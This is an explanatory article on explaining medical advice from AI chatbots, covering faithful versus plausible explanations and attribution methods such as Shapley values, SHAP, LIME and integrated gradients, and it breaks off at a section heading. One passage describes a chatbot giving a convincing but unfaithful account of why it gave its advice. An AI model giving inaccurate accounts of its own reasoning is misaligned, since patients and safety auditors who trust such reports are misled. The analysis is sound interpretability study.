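# Explaining medical advice from AI chatbots when no part of the patient's input can be shown to have caused it

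## What does it mean to explain a chatbot's medical advice?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT are programs that answer written questions in ordinary language, and many people now ask them about their health. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives a similar figure of 32% over the past year. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI's own count in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). People who get advice this way may well want to know the reason for it, but often nobody can explain it fully, because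 nobody can show that a particular word or fact in the person's message produced the advice.

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes tells a chatbot that her jaw has ached for two days, she is breathless on the stairs and she feels nauseous. She asks if it is indigestion. The chatbot tells her to seek emergency care now. The advice is sensible, since an aching jaw, breathlessness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack even without chest pain. She then asks why it gave that advice.

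### How a chatbot produces an answer

The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The chatbot's software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. If x is the input and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

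P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token in the chatbot's answer depends on the input and on every token already written. Once the answer contains the words "seek emergency care", those words influence the rest of it, including any reasons that follow.

Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder, 2026), written for medical readers, describes it as a series of layers that pass information forward until the model predicts the next token. In the attention layers, the model processes each token using information from other tokens in the text, and it calculates how much to use from each one anew for every text. This is how "diabetes" near the start of the woman's message can affect how the model processes "jaw"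 later on.

The model's response to all this depends on its weights, the numbers set during training (billions of them in a large model). Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further towards the behaviour they want. OpenAI reports that it uses dedicated training for health conversations and that one of its models has become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. So the model may already have a tendency to send people to hospital before the woman types anything.

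Chance also affects the advice, because the software usually samples the next token, drawing at random but picking likelier tokens more often. The same message can therefore get a different answer on a second run, as Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) point out in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*. Suppose the chatbot would send the woman to emergency care in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth would suggest that she ring her own doctor in the morning. Anyone explaining the advice she got then has to say why emergency care was so likely and acknowledge that she could have got the other reply.

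The woman's message is only part of x. The company that runs the chatbot normally places system instructions ahead of the conversation, where the user does not see them. The input also includes earlier turns of the conversation and may include stored memory from past ones. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can also draw on connected medical records and data from Apple Health. Some chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Some models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and that text becomes input as well. These other sources complicate even a simple test such as deleting the word "diabetes" from the woman's message, because the input still contains that fact if her connected record lists it.

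### Cause, justification and what would change the advice

If the woman asks "Why did it tell me that?", she may want to know what caused the output, meaning which parts of her input led to this text and through which parts of the model. She may want a justification, meaning reasons and evidence that support the advice, whether or not they produced it. Or she may want to know what would change the advice, for example whether the chatbot would still have sent her to hospital if she had left out the breathlessness, or if she were 30.

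These questions can have different answers. Suppose the company's system instructions tell the model to recommend emergency care to anyone who reports both breathlessness and nausea, and the model simply follows them. Then the instruction and those two symptoms caused the advice, and her jaw and her diabetes had nothing to do with it. The justification is still the same, though, and a doctor who gave it would probably start with the jaw and the diabetes. Removing the nausea might change the advice, but only if nothing else in her message would have led the model to give it anyway.

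Researchers call an answer to the last question a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design* describes it as the smallest actionable change that would reverse an undesirable prediction, and credits Sandra Wachter and colleagues with the first formal account. The idea suits a forecast of poor sleep, because a person can try to sleep better by changing a habit. It fits the woman's case less well, because she cannot change her age and would gain nothing by altering the symptoms she reports to get a diagnosis of indigestion. She can correct a mistake, for instance if the ache is in a tooth that broke last week, and knowing which facts the advice depends on helps her do that.

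The literature on medical AI often fails to distinguish the cause of a system's output from the justification for it. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that explainability is not well defined and quotes several definitions. Julia Amann and colleagues define it as a characteristic that lets a person reconstruct why a system came up with its predictions, which requires identifying the cause. Tianhua Chen and colleagues define it as the ability to present and adequately justify the rationale behind a recommendation. A chatbot that explained its advice with a good summary of cardiology guidelines would come close to meeting Chen's definition but could fail Amann's completely.

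### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of what caused a chatbot's advice may be false, and the error may be hard to notice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

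Suppose the chatbot tells the woman, "I advised emergency care because you have diabetes and your jaw aches." Most readers would find that plausible. But the words "I advised … because" make it a claim about what caused the advice, so it is unfaithful if the hidden instruction about breathlessness and nausea produced the advice. Suppose the chatbot instead writes that diabetes raises the risk of heart disease and that a heart attack can cause jaw pain. This answer uses nearly the same facts but makes no claim about the chatbot, so it cannot be unfaithful. It is a justification, which the woman or her doctor can check against medical knowledge.

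Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to how the model works, however carefully they read it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking readers whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. An explanation can also help readers make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what mattered to the model. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, since sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing true from them about how the model works.

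They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who believes such an explanation of a reoffending prediction. If the chatbot's advice is right and the woman goes to hospital, a false explanation of where the advice came from does her little harm that night. It does much more harm when the advice is wrong and the explanation makes it convincing, or when somebody uses the explanation to predict what the chatbot will tell the next patient.

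There is reason to be wary of the explanations a chatbot gives for its advice, because it generates them by the same next-token prediction as the rest of its text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that nobody can guarantee that an explanation generated this way is the real reason for the answer. Fuellen and colleagues add that a language model has no direct access to its own internal computations. A chatbot's explanations may still be accurate in some cases, and experiments are needed to measure how often they are.

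An explanation can't be expected to be perfectly faithful, because it is shorter and simpler than the process it describes and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that critics will always find inputs on which a given method fails. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what it will be used for.

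### What the patient, the doctor and the safety auditor need

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes for which people explain things to one another: to learn, to check what the explainer believes, to correct those beliefs, to find the part to blame, to justify and to persuade. The woman, the doctor who treats her and the person responsible for the chatbot's safety do not all want an explanation for the same purpose.

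To decide whether to go to hospital tonight, the woman needs a reason strong enough to act on, in words she understands. She also needs to know which facts the advice assumes, so that she can correct any that are wrong. An account of the model's internal computations would not help her with either. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) recommends that explanations for patients offer reassurance, use everyday language and build trust, for example by comparing the patient with others who had similar symptoms. Everyday language is surely right, but reassurance is a questionable aim when she may be having a heart attack. She could also easily mistake "your symptoms are like those of other patients" for the cause of the advice, when it is only a helpful comparison.

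The doctor in the emergency department will learn far more about her heart from an examination and tests than from the chatbot's advice, but might still want to know whether the advice was based on any new information. If the chatbot only reacted to the symptoms in her message, she can tell the doctor about those herself. If it drew on an old test result in her connected records that she forgot to mention, the doctor should look at that result.

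Doctors and other staff also need to know when to rely on a system. Hildt describes a machine-learning tool that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests, without giving any reason. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than dispatchers had, and did so faster. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts. The missing explanation could be part of the reason, but Hildt notes that no study has investigated why the dispatchers behaved as they did. The tool also raised a fairly high number of false alarms, which would make anyone slower to act on its alerts.

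A safety auditor is less concerned with this woman than with the thousands of people who will send similar messages, some of whom the chatbot may tell to take an antacid. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) describes the paperwork that clinical safety officers use in Britain's National Health Service. A hazard log records what could go wrong and what controls are in place, a safety case presents the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitoring continues after release. The NHS standards behind these documents are written for software that always gives the same output for the same input. For software that doesn't, Gigiu proposes using evidence from explanation methods, though the proposal is still conceptual and its worked example is a simulated sepsis alarm.

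Faithfulness matters most for this purpose. If the officer writes in the hazard log that the chatbot reacts to jaw pain in people with diabetes, but it actually reacts to breathlessness with nausea, the officer has recorded a safeguard that does not exist. A diabetic patient who reports only an aching jaw then faces a risk that nobody has recorded.

One explanation is unlikely to serve all of these people. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports an argument by sceptics of explainability that an account useful to manufacturers and auditors may tell a doctor almost nothing, while one simple enough for patients may also be of little use to a doctor. Mesinovic and colleagues, who want explainability to be required, make a similar point about machine-learning experts, nurses and regulators. Since both sides accept this, a demand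 that a chatbot "be explainable" is incomplete unless it specifies who the explanation is for and what they need it for.

### A calculator with fixed inputs

For some medical software, "which input mattered?" has a clear answer. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that decides with a simple score whether a patient with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day:

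s = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

An ECG is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Each item counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a patient qualifies with a total of 2 or more. The score is a made-up illustration, not a validated clinical tool.

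The patient is over 65 and has an abnormal ECG. While the troponin result is pending, the score is 1.5, which is too low to qualify. When the result comes back raised, the nurse updates that field, the score becomes 2.5 and the patient qualifies. A physician asks why, and the nurse names the ECG and the troponin. Anyone can check this answer by hand. Removing either the abnormal ECG or the raised troponin would lower the score to 1.5, and the patient would not qualify. Removing the half point for age would lower it only to 2.0, which still qualifies, so the nurse was right to leave age out. Here one formula gives both the cause of the output and what would change it. Whether the formula is good medicine is a separate question that only clinical evidence could answer.

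Then the clinic adds a chatbot. The physician asks what would happen if only the troponin changed from raised to normal, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards same-day review. When the nurse enters the new troponin result, both the recommendation and the reasons change, but the staff no longer have a fixed list of factors to check the change against. Pafla and colleagues wrote this dialogue themselves, so it illustrates that loss but isn't evidence of how real chatbots behave. They consider a system explainable when people can change something, predict the effect and check the system against that prediction. In their view, neither fluent reasons nor inspecting the model's internals can replace this.

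The woman with the aching jaw could not use the score, because she has had no ECG or blood test and the score has no field for jaw pain. The chatbot accepted her message as she wrote it, but anyone who asks which input mattered must first decide what counts as an input. It might be the word "jaw", the statement that her jaw has ached for two days, or the clinical fact of jaw pain in a 61-year-old with diabetes.

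## How does feature attribution work, and what changes with a chatbot?

Feature attribution gives each feature of an input a numerical score for how much it contributed to the output. A feature is any part of the input that can be scored, such as a word, a sentence or a clinical fact like age. Researchers designed the best-known methods for programs that take a fixed set of inputs and return a single number, so this section starts with such a program before turning to a chatbot.

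Suppose a triage program takes two facts about a patient, whether she is over 60 and whether she reports jaw pain, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how urgently she needs care. If v stands for the score, the program gives:

v(none) = 0.10, v(age) = 0.20, v(pain) = 0.50, v(both) = 0.80

The woman with the aching jaw scores 0.80, which is 0.70 more than a patient with neither feature. Feature attribution divides that 0.70 between her age and her jaw pain.

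### Shapley values

The simplest approach is ablation: removing one feature and checking whether the output changes. Removing the woman's age lowers her score by 0.30, and removing her pain lowers it by 0.60. These add up to 0.90, which is more than the total to be divided among the features, because age and pain together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and ablation counts the extra amount twice.

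The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a payoff among the players in a game, avoids the double counting. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the output when features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order | Age adds | Pain adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first, then pain | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Pain first, then age | 0.30 | 0.40 |
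| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Age gets 0.20 and pain gets 0.50, and these sum to the rise of 0.70. On its own, age adds 0.10 and pain adds 0.40. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally. For any number of features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two features it is always 1/2, which gives the averages in the table.

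Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that the Shapley value is the only method of dividing an output into a sum of credits that meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. This uniqueness is a large part of the Shapley value's appeal.

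Shapley values are easy to misread, however. The program would give a younger patient with the same pain a score of 0.50, not the 0.60 that a Shapley value of 0.20 for age seems to imply. Shapley values divide the score fairly among the features, so someone who wants to know what would change the advice needs the ablation instead.

### How SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients reach their numbers

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so there is no direct way to compute v(age). Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, instead uses the model's average output for patients who share the known features. To make this practical, it usually assumes that the features are independent and fills in the missing ones from other patients' records. A further shortcut is to replace each missing feature with its average value.

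Calculating the formula in full takes too long when there are many features. A version called Kernel SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of feature groups and fits a simple additive formula to the results, with one number per feature. The fit must match the model exactly when no features are present and when all are. Among the other groups, it gives the most weight to those that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 20 features, a group of one gets a weight of 0.05 and a group of ten gets about 0.000001. For the triage program, the fit again gives 0.20 and 0.50.

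LIME, an earlier method, also fits an additive formula. For a text, it deletes words at random to make several hundred variants, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. The fitted numbers are the words' scores. They depend on how quickly the weight falls off, which the user chooses. Suppose the full triage input has a weight of 1, an input with one feature missing has a weight of 0.5, and the empty input has a weight of 0.25. LIME then gives age about 0.23 and pain about 0.53, which add up to more than the 0.70 they are supposed to explain. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and do not recover the Shapley values.

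Integrated gradients works differently, because it uses the model's internal calculations. It starts from a neutral input, called the baseline, and moves in small steps towards the real one. At each step it measures the gradient, meaning how fast the output would rise if one input rose slightly. It then averages each input's gradients and multiplies by the distance that input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for input i on the way from x′ to x

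We can apply this to the triage program by letting age (a) and pain (p) vary continuously from 0 to 1 and defining the score as 0.10 + 0.10a + 0.40p + 0.20ap, which gives the same four outputs as before. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for age rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20. The gradient for pain rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and averages 0.50.

A word can't be varied gradually as a number can, but a language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to coded hospital records, describes the usual procedure. The baseline is an uninformative input, such as a list of zeros. The method scores each number in the embedding, then adds the scores to get one for the token.

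### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

A transformer's attention layers use weights to combine information from different tokens, and these weights resemble an attribution. *Explainability of Large Language Models* gives the formula for them. A large weight on "jaw" does not prove that the jaw mattered, though it is easy to read it that way because the weights require no extra computation.

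But the weight only measures how much information the model took from that position, not whether the information raised or lowered the chance of "seek emergency care", or whether later layers used it. After the first layer, the position of "jaw" also holds information from other words, so a large weight there may reflect information about diabetes. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could sometimes alter the attention weights without much effect on the prediction. The paper's own comparison used a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Attention often fell on punctuation, common function words and the start-of-text marker, while integrated gradients highlighted words like "wonderful". The study was small and judged the highlights by eye, but its results fit the earlier critique.

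*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compared attention with SHAP in a model that predicts sepsis from intensive-care measurements. Both methods gave high weight to heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, but they partly differed on glucose and white blood cell count. SHAP gave more weight to laboratory values that directly affected the predicted risk, while attention sometimes gave more weight to vital signs that staff record often. Combining attention with gradients can help, according to *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), but then the gradients supply the link to the output that attention alone lacks.

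### Which output is the attribution for?

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all need a fixed list of features, a meaningful way for a feature to be absent, and a model that outputs a single number and returns the same one each time. The triage program meets all these conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the mathematics, concludes that there is "no assumption-free" method, and recommends that anyone who publishes attribution scores report the choices behind them. With a chatbot, these choices are harder to make and affect the result more.

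The chatbot's answer to the woman is several paragraphs of text, which someone has to reduce to a number. The easiest way is to look at a single token. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) has a model rate a patient's risk as HIGH or LOW, then takes the logarithm of the probability of HIGH divided by the probability of LOW. If HIGH has a probability of 0.8 and LOW has 0.2, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A gradient method can then score every input token, which the paper does only for illustration.

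The woman did not ask for a one-word rating, though, and a model may handle a rating and a free-text reply differently. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) compares multiple-choice with free-text triage. It finds that, at the token where the model gives its decision, none of the internal features identified as medical were among the 20 most active in any of 180 pairs of case and model. The first token of a free-text reply may be "I'm" or "Jaw", and explaining why the model produced it would tell her very little.

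Another option is to keep the model's whole answer and calculate how likely that exact text would be if the input were different. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this with seven prompts and small models such as GPT-2. But the exact text contains much more than the advice. If the reply says "jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack", the word "jaw" in the woman's message made the word "jaw" in the reply far more likely. The word in her message will get a high score for that, even if she would have received the same advice without it.

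Comparing answers by meaning instead of exact wording does not fully solve this, because a reply that no longer mentions the jaw has also changed in meaning. The comparison can also be unreliable. *MaxShapley* (2025), a paper on how search chatbots should credit their sources, used a language model to grade whole answers. Two answers that a human reader would consider equivalent averaged 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. *MaxShapley* therefore breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point.

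For the woman's question, the most useful target is probably whether the reply tells her to go to hospital now. Someone could run the same message many times and measure the fraction of replies that tell her to go. This needs many runs and a rule for how to count replies such as "see a doctor today, and go to emergency care if it gets worse". If the true fraction is 0.9, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.09, so a feature that changes the fraction by 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A hundred runs would reduce the standard error to 0.03.

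*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) notes that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. The formula works with any number, but it provides no way to choose one that represents the advice.

### Words, phrases or clinical facts

Whoever runs the attribution also has to choose what counts as a feature. Tokens are the natural unit for the model, but a score for half of "breathless" means little to a patient. Whole words are better but still divide "type 2 diabetes" into three. Smaller units more often depend on their neighbours for their meaning, as "no" does in "no chest pain". *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which scores the words in transcripts from people tested for dementia, notes that the same word can get a different score each time it occurs, and that the scores are not probabilities or clinical effect sizes.

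The choice of unit for one part of the input can change the score of another part. Suppose the triage program reads text and recognises pain only if both "jaw" and "aches" are present. If these count as one phrase, age gets 0.20 as before. If they count as two words, the Shapley formula gives each word about 0.27 and age drops to 0.17, even though the program and the patient are the same.

An attribution list based only on the woman's message also leaves out the rest of the model's input. If the hidden instruction about breathlessness and nausea produced the advice, the list could correctly attribute the advice entirely to those two symptoms among her words, but it would omit the instruction that made them matter. Only someone who can see and vary the instructions can score them.

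### What happens when words are missing

The triage program records an absent feature as an unticked box, but removing a feature from a message means deleting words or replacing them. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) give an example of deletion in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They trained a model to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They then wrote a short note about a fictional 65-year-old woman with diabetes, chest pain and raised heart markers, and used LIME to make 500 variants of it by removing words. The model gave a 0.778 probability of a long stay to a variant that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease". It scored 86 of the 500 variants (17.2%) above 0.75, including some that were close to nonsense.

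The model can be right to give broken text a high score, because the remaining words may be enough for the prediction. But LIME bases its own scores on how the model responds to text unlike anything in its training data, and those responses may not apply to the notes doctors write. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) includes a method that fills each gap with words predicted by another language model. This keeps the text readable, but in a medical message it might insert a symptom the patient does not have.

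Deleting a detail cleanly may not remove the information it carried. If "61-year-old" is taken out of the woman's message, the model may still partly infer her age from her type 2 diabetes. SHAP would average over other ages, but someone has to decide whose ages to use. Ages drawn from the whole population would create unrealistic patients, such as a six-year-old with type 2 diabetes who gets breathless on the stairs. Ages drawn from patients like her would be more realistic, but then her other symptoms carry some of the information about her age. Age, diabetes and heart symptoms are related, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

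### Answers that vary, and the number of runs

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies what happens to Shapley values when the model's answers vary between runs. The credits add up to the right total only because every intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, which cancels it out. In the triage example, the calculation adds v(age) to find age's credit and subtracts it to find pain's credit. If the program returns 0.20 for v(age) the first time and 0.30 the second, age still gets 0.20, but pain gets 0.45 instead of 0.50. The credits then sum to 0.65, although the rise was 0.70.

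Storing each output and reusing it restores the correct total. Naudot and colleagues warn that this may make the model seem more consistent to users than it is, because the calculation uses only one sampled output for each version of the message. Averaging several runs makes the scores steadier, but the total may still be wrong if outputs are sampled anew each time.

They tested their methods with the OpenAI model gpt-4.1-mini. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, and each symptom was a feature. They measured how similar each answer was in meaning to the answer for the full list. The version that stored outputs came closest to the standard Shapley calculation. Removing one symptom at a time was much faster, but its agreement with the standard scores varied noticeably with the number of symptoms. Because the standard calculation served as the correct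 answer, the test shows how well the shortcuts approximate Shapley values, but not whether those values describe the model faithfully. They say that they use diagnosis only as an illustration.

Time is the more immediate obstacle. Each feature can be present or absent, so n features make 2ⁿ versions of the input. If the woman's message and her chatbot's stored notes about her contain 20 phrases, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions. At five seconds per reply, running them one after another would take about 61 days. Generating ten replies for each version, to allow for chance, would take more than a year and a half.

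There are several ways to reduce this:

| Approach | Model runs for 20 phrases |
|---|---|
| Every combination, with stored outputs | 1,048,576 |
| Sample of 10 runs per feature | 200 |
| Sliding window of three neighbouring phrases | 144 |
| Full message, then one phrase removed at a time | 21 |

The sampling rule comes from *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which scores the documents a model retrieves instead of the words in a prompt. Five documents give 32 combinations, so the method can try them all. The sliding window is one of Naudot and colleagues' methods. It tries every combination of three neighbouring phrases while leaving the rest of the message in place, then moves along by one phrase. It would never remove the jaw pain and the nausea together if they were at opposite ends of the message, and two facts with identical effects can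 get different scores because of their positions.

Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs, often 20 or 30 for one target. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which the user of a closed chatbot does not have. It also has to run the model on inputs partway between a blank and "jaw", which do not correspond to any word.

### Influence through text already written

An attribution that covers only the user's message misses the influence of the chatbot's earlier words on its later ones. Suppose the chatbot first writes "These can be signs of a heart attack" and then "Seek emergency care now". Much of the influence on the second sentence may come from the first, which came from the woman's symptoms. Walker and Ewetz observe that the usual approach scores each generated sentence against the prompt and discards the influence of the text the model has already written.

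Their method, CAGE, accounts for that influence. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the user or the model. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. Then it multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

In the woman's case, suppose the sentence about a heart attack gets 0.8 of its influence from her symptoms and 0.2 from her diabetes. The advice gets 0.7 from the heart-attack sentence, 0.2 directly from the symptoms and 0.1 directly from the diabetes. The usual approach would count only the direct influences, 0.2 and 0.1. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the heart-attack sentence, which gives the symptoms 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the diabetes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24.

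Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models solved maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and a good attribution would spread the credit fairly evenly over the sentences that mattered. CAGE did better than the usual approach in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but the scores were modest, between 0.15 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In another test, they removed the highest-scoring sentences first and measured how quickly the original answer became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with average gains of 11% on question-answering and fact-listing tasks and 16% on maths.

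None of this involved medical advice. The removal test also creates the same kind of broken text as other deletion methods, so it favours explanations that predict how a model reacts to gaps. A more serious limitation for triage is that Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero, because these produced unstable results as they passed along the paths. If the woman mentions that she broke a tooth last week, that should count against emergency care, but CAGE could not show this.

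CAGE also adds nothing when the advice is the first thing the model writes, because there is no earlier generated text to trace. It could help if a reasoning trace came before the advice, but only for someone with access to the full trace and the model's probabilities. Its graph connects pieces of text and doesn't show which parts of the network produced the output.

### What attribution finds in medical text

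Most medical studies of these methods concern classifiers rather than chatbots. A classifier of medical text reads one document and returns a probability for each of a few fixed categories. Researchers usually have the model and can rerun it without variation. They therefore largely avoid the output and repeatability problems, but still have difficulty choosing units and removing text.

Miok and colleagues' length-of-stay model used 467 discharge summaries from patients with kidney stones. They took LIME's ten highest-scoring words from each of 20 summaries and counted which appeared most often. Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" ranked high. Terms like "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" came to the top only after they filtered out symbols and common words. In a separate test, removing the first one or two words on LIME's list sharply reduced the model's confidence,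 but the effect levelled off after three or four. A doctor who read all ten words as reasons for the prediction would therefore mostly be reading words that made little difference to the model's confidence.

The trivial highlights, which Miok and colleagues treat as a weakness of the explanation method, could be accurate. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, and found components that respond to line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names. Such marks may correlate with patients' outcomes, for instance because staff write longer notes about sicker people. A model could learn to use them, and a highlight on an underscore would then correctly show what the model relied on. Filtering it out would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful, and would hide a flaw that a safety auditor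 needs to find.

One way to check an attribution is to compare methods. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a classifier that judges whether medical research papers used rigorous methods. The sample had 200 papers and 80,901 tokens, with extra papers on which the model was unsure. Both methods gave high importance to sensible words such as "randomized" and "blind". When the researchers masked tokens in order of importance, the two methods predicted the effect on the classifier about equally well, with scores of 0.222 and 0.225.

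Yet their scores for individual tokens had a correlation of only 0.367. Part of the difference may come from the baseline for integrated gradients, a text made entirely of padding. The classifier gave this empty text an 11.7% chance of being a rigorous study, while 41.5% of the papers in the sample were rigorous. Words that point towards rigour may therefore look more important than they are. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

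The researchers also had GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024, choose which tokens to mask and work out their importance from the results. It scored between 0.025 and 0.029 on the same masking test, and its token scores had almost no correlation with those of the other two methods. It tried more combinations than SHAP, so a lack of data was probably not the cause. Explaining each paper this way cost about a dollar.

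## Why might no part of the patient's message account for the advice?

Suppose someone deletes each phrase of the woman's message in turn, and the chatbot tells her to seek emergency care every time. Something she wrote may still have caused the advice. A symptom could have an effect too small to see in a few runs, or a second symptom could make up for whichever one is missing, and better tests can find causes like these. But the advice may also have come from the model's training or from instructions that the woman never saw, in which case no test on her words alone will find the cause.

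### When either symptom would have been enough

Overdetermination occurs when several features would each have been enough to produce the same answer. For example, a simplified chatbot, here called the OR chatbot, recommends emergency care whenever a message mentions jaw ache or breathlessness. It ignores everything else and always gives the same reply to the same message. Its output is written as 1 for emergency care and 0 for any other advice.

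The woman mentions both symptoms, so the output is 1. It stays at 1 if she leaves out the jaw ache, and it stays at 1 if she leaves out the breathlessness. Ablation therefore gives both symptoms a score of 0, even though the advice would change if she left out both. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the symptoms could be added, gives each of them 1/2:

| Order (OR chatbot) | Jaw ache adds | Breathlessness adds |
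|---|---|---|
| Jaw ache first | 1 | 0 |
| Breathlessness first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The AND chatbot recommends emergency care only if a message mentions both symptoms. Now the advice changes if she leaves out either one, so ablation gives each symptom a score of 1. The Shapley values are the same as before:

| Order (AND chatbot) | Jaw ache adds | Breathlessness adds |
|---|---|---|
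| Jaw ache first | 0 | 1 |
| Breathlessness first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A display that credits each symptom with half of the advice would be correct for both chatbots, so the woman could not tell from it which one she was using. The difference matters if she realises that her jaw ache comes from a tooth that broke last week. Without the jaw ache, the OR chatbot would still send her to hospital because she is breathless, but the AND chatbot would not.

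Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe the same weakness in removing one item at a time. If two items play the same critical role and either one would be enough, both score zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the reference method assigned 3, 11 and 0 points to three roles in a team of language models. Removing one role at a time gave 0, 8 and 0, so the first role got no credit even though it had contributed.

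Comparing the two kinds of score can reveal the redundancy. The ablation scores add up to 0 for the OR chatbot and 2 for the AND chatbot, while the output is 1. With two features, a sum below 1 means that either can replace the other, and a sum above 1 means that they depend on each other. In a longer message, three symptoms might each be enough to produce the advice, so finding the redundancy requires removing larger groups of phrases. A message with twenty phrases has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Redundancy is likely in medical messages because the symptoms of an illness tend to occur together.

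### What counts as the cause when there is a backup

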